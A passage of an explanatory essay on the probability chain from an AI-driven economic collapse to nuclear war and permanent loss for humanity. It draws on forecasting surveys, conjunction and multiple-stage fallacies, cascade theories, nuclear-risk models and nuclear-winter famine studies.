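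Even with that much data, the comparison could mislead us if AI caused both the collapse and the war. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress brings a 30 percent chance of economic collapse and, through an arms race, a 4 percent chance of nuclear war. Slow progress brings a 5 percent chance of collapse and a 1 percent chance of war. Suppose also that a collapse doesn't affect the chance of war. Nuclear war would still occur in 3.6 percent of the futures with a collapse and only 2.3 percent of those without one, because most collapses would happen when progress is fast, which is also when the arms race makes war more likely. The formula gives the effect of the collapse only if we compare futures that are otherwise alike.

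### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

A story with many steps can never be more probable than its least probable step, but people often judge it to be, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent and the second group's was 0.47 percent, although an invasion is only one of many possible reasons for a break.

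The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a cause. The economic argument is easy to imagine for the same reason, since each link explains the next. CitriniResearch's memo adds a product manager who now drives for Uber, a detail that makes the collapse feel more real without making it more likely.

A detailed story can still be useful if nobody treats its vividness as evidence that it is likely. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main difficulty with catastrophic AI risk is that analysts haven't thought of many of the possible events, so they can't assign them probabilities. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

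Carpenter and colleagues take as their model an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Detail helps in this exercise because an insurer needs to know which buildings the wind would contaminate. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain pessimism, since an underwriter can give an elaborate but implausible story a very low probability. Underwriters could assess CitriniResearch's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios in the same way.

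### Why multiplying can give too low an answer

The same arithmetic can also give too low a probability. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him about a 50 percent chance of surviving each one, or about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. One result doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but the method had a weakness. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 percent.

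Estimating each link without assuming that the earlier ones have held can make the whole chain look too unlikely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone estimating link 5 might think of India and Pakistan in 1999, when both governments kept the fighting limited. But if the first four links have held, governments have already failed to stop a collapse, settle a dispute or contain a war, which suggests they may be unusually bad at avoiding disaster. If every link's true probability were 1.5 times our estimate, the probability of the whole chain would be more than 11 times our answer.

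We also underestimate the chance if we count only one route. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, and the total risk includes them all. If each had a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be about 14 in 10,000. Similarly, showing that the Citrini scenario is unlikely addresses only one route to an AI-driven collapse. The six links avoid this problem only if we define each one broadly, so that link 1 covers a crash in AI investment or a cyberattack as well as mass unemployment.

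However, listing more routes can push estimates too high. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a random American had died from natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent. Forecasters who separately estimate four ways for an economy to collapse may overestimate the total in the same way.

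Another reply to the conjunction criticism is that the links can share a cause, which makes the full sequence more likely than if they were independent. In the example with fast and slow AI progress, the overall chance is 17.5 percent for collapse and 2.5 percent for nuclear war. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.44 percent, but because they share a cause it is 0.63 percent. The shared cause doesn't support the claim that collapse leads to war, because in the example collapse adds no risk of war.

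None of these estimates can exceed the total risk of nuclear catastrophe, because they cover only the catastrophes that follow an AI-driven collapse. If the total risk over 20 years is 1 percent, the highest figure in the table, about 0.7 percent, would mean that most of that risk comes from catastrophes that follow such a collapse.

### Whether disruptions spread or stop

Cascade theories give a reason to expect high conditional probabilities. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, uses "synchronous failure" to mean a crisis in which several systems fail at about the same time and make one another worse. He and ten colleagues (2015) describe three patterns. Stress can build up slowly in one system until the system suddenly gives way. Several moderate stresses can combine to overwhelm a society that could have handled any one of them alone. A failure can also spread along the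 connections between systems, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

One of their examples is the 2008 food crisis. Expensive oil raised the cost of farming and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to protect their own people, importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy what was left, and the price of Thai rice roughly tripled in about six months. In April Haiti's senators dismissed the prime minister after food riots.

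Government decisions had spread the crisis from country to country, and changes in policy then helped to ease it. In May the United States dropped its objection to Japan selling off rice it had imported from America and elsewhere, and prices began to fall before Japan had shipped any. There was unrest in many countries, but states didn't go to war over grain.

Rivals can also be cautious when their economies are in trouble. In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in the Galwan valley, and at least 24 died. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and India's output from April to June was nearly a quarter lower than a year earlier. But the soldiers used clubs and stones, largely because their governments had agreed in 1996 not to use firearms near the line. Their commanders kept talking, and the fighting did not spread.

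Cascade theories are better at explaining how a crisis spread than at predicting whether the next one will. To measure how often disruption spreads, we would also need to count the shocks that didn't spread, and researchers have less reason to study those. But someone who has already allowed for aid and caution in the conditional probabilities can't use them to lower the final estimate again.

Homer-Dixon's most useful point for the economic argument is his emphasis on timing. Aid depends on somebody being able to give it, as Japan could in 2008 because its warehouses were full. Countries that collapsed at different times could still get help. A simultaneous collapse would weaken the usual responses when governments most needed them.

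### What forecasts of nuclear war measure

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports what the Forecasting Research Institute calls the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk. The institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, for the chance that, before 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, equivalent to constant risks of about 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000 a year.

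The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them putting the chance at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 18.5 percent or more. The superforecasters' estimates deserve some extra weight because of their forecasting records, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolve within six months.

An earlier tournament suggests that even good forecasters struggle with such small probabilities. Williams and colleagues report that in 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10 percent by 2050. That would mean about 800 million deaths, yet superforecasters later gave only a 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths. The earlier tournament had a different panel and a deadline five years later, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the gap.

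Survey respondents also estimated how their forecasts would change if fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year. The median expert would multiply their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 3.1, and the median superforecaster by 2.8. Multiplying each group's overall forecast by these factors gives roughly 15 percent for the experts and 3 percent for the superforecasters. These are the closest published figures to the combined probability of links 5 and 6, which is 2 percent under the invented values above. Replacing that 2 percent with the survey figures raises the chance of the whole chain from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 5,000 for the experts or 1 in 29,000 for the superforecasters.

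Those results are probably too high for most wars that an economic collapse might cause. They include catastrophes that would have happened without the fighting, and they concern the two largest arsenals. For fighting between India and Pakistan, the median expert raised the risk by only 40 percent, and the median superforecaster didn't raise it. An AI-driven collapse is easier to imagine in India than in the United States, so the chain's early links look strongest in a region where forecasters think fighting adds least to the risk of a very large nuclear war.

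The survey covered events such as nuclear tests, terrorist attacks, summits and an American withdrawal from NATO, but not an economic collapse. The question closest to state fragility was about changes in how democratic each nuclear-armed country was, but the researchers left out the results because a typographical error had given participants different versions. AI appeared mainly in connection with nuclear command systems. Experts thought that a joint assessment of its risks there, with a moratorium on the most dangerous uses, would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a fifth.

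We therefore can't use the survey to estimate the chance of nuclear war after a collapse. Even if it had included that question, the answers wouldn't necessarily have measured the effect of the collapse. Williams and colleagues warn that a forecaster who learns of an event may also revise other beliefs. For example, an arms treaty might lower someone's forecast because it shows that relations have improved, rather than because of its terms. News of an economic collapse could similarly lead forecasters to expect an AI arms race.

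Participants also had trouble keeping their answers consistent. Some said, for instance, that the risk would rise if an event happened and also if it didn't, which is impossible. The researchers discarded at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants for such reasons, though the discarded forecasts made up less than 5 percent of the total.

Researchers who build models instead divide the problem into steps. Baum and colleagues describe a model by Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who estimates the yearly risk that a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis leads to a full nuclear war between Russia and the United States. He multiplies four numbers. Events that could start such a crisis happen about 0.06 times a year, and a third of them become crises. Hellman then assumes that 10 to 50 percent of crises lead to nuclear use, and that 10 to 50 percent of those uses lead to full-scale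 war.

The probability of the whole chain is between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year, or 0.4 to 9 percent over 20 years. All of that variation comes from the two steps with no historical record. The starting rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three events.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modeled a different danger, a war between the same two countries that begins with a false alarm. In their model, an alarm in the American system goes first to an automatic conference of duty officers, then to a threat assessment, and then to a conference that briefs the president. The officers may dismiss it at each stage. The model treats alarms during a crisis separately from alarms in calm periods, and it includes the possibility that a government mistakes a terrorist's nuclear bomb for an attack by the other country.

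The upper end of their range was about 7 percent a year. If the true risk had been that high for the past 50 years, the chance of getting through them without such a war would have been less than 3 percent. The fact that no such war happened doesn't completely rule out a figure that high, but it makes it hard to believe.

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route. Their 14 scenarios fall into two groups. Either a state deliberately uses nuclear weapons first in response to some threat, or it fires in the false belief that it is already under nuclear attack:

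rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

They also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but decline to estimate the total probability. Historians disagree about how close those incidents came to nuclear war, so any estimate would involve a lot of guesswork.

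None of the 14 scenarios is an economic collapse, but the formula shows how one could affect the risk. Baum and colleagues note that international tension makes threats and some kinds of false alarm more frequent, and makes a government more likely to act on them. If a collapse raised all four terms by half, the rate of nuclear war would rise to 2.25 times its previous level, even though no single term had changed dramatically. The model does not cover whether a collapse would raise tension at all, which is the question at link 3.

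### From one bomb to a full exchange

These figures combine nuclear wars of very different sizes. A small weapon that a losing army fires at advancing troops might kill hundreds or thousands of people. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year. Both death tolls are far below the survey's threshold of 10 million.

Many forecasters expect the first use of a nuclear weapon to stay limited. If a state deliberately detonated one before 2030, the median expert would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 4, implying a chance of roughly 20 percent that more than 10 million people would die by 2045. The median superforecaster would multiply the risk by 6.7, implying a chance of roughly 7 percent. Some participants argued that so many deaths would require attacks on many cities. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes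 a pilot study that also separates nuclear use from later escalation, and tests whether forecasters and experts agree about them.

In larger wars, most of the deaths could come from hunger. Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. They also modelled wars between India and Pakistan. In the smallest, the two countries use 100 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The explosions kill 27 million people, and soot from the fires reduces harvests around the world, so about 250 million more people starve by the end of the second year. If the countries instead use 250 much larger weapons, the explosions kill about 127 million people and roughly 2 billion starve.

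Two assumptions strongly affect these figures. The first is how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. In 2018 a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the war with 100 bombs and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause much cooling. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers replied that the team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn and had ended the fire simulation too early. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that the amount of fuel matters a great deal, so a burning city centre could cause much more cooling than a suburb.

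The famine estimates also assume that countries stop trading food. Continued trade and a quick switch to hardier crops could save many people. An economic collapse before the war would make both harder, since bankrupt governments would have smaller food reserves and importers might have no money or credit. The collapse could therefore increase deaths even if it did not change the chance of war.

### From catastrophe to permanent loss

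Even billions of deaths wouldn't necessarily be permanent in the sense that writers on existential risk mean. Sienicki and Sienicki add another conditional step:

P(permanent loss after a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

*Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome if a nuclear catastrophe happens. The paper gives no numbers by design, so the ones here are invented. If the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 40,000 and *Q* is 95 percent, the chance of permanent loss by this route is 1 in 800,000.

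The paper counts three outcomes as permanent loss: humans become extinct, survivors lose the ability to restore a functioning civilisation, or people survive but lose any meaningful influence over their future. The RAND team found no plausible way for a nuclear war to kill everyone. The economic argument leads most directly to the second outcome, because survivors' ability to rebuild depends on what the collapse and the war leave them.

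Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for calling any loss permanent. Somebody has to explain why the survivors could never reorganise and rebuild enough capacity for a viable future, even one without today's institutions or technology. Showing that the damage would be exceptional or that recovery would take centuries isn't enough.

They also point out that the same institutions may prevent a catastrophe and help with recovery from it. This matters especially in the economic argument, where governments are already weak before the war starts. West Germany and Japan recovered quickly after 1945 partly because the United States had an undamaged economy and chose to help. After a worldwide collapse and a nuclear war, there might be no such country, and recovery could take far longer. That is a good reason to choose a lower value for *Q*, but it doesn't explain why billions of survivors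 would never rebuild.
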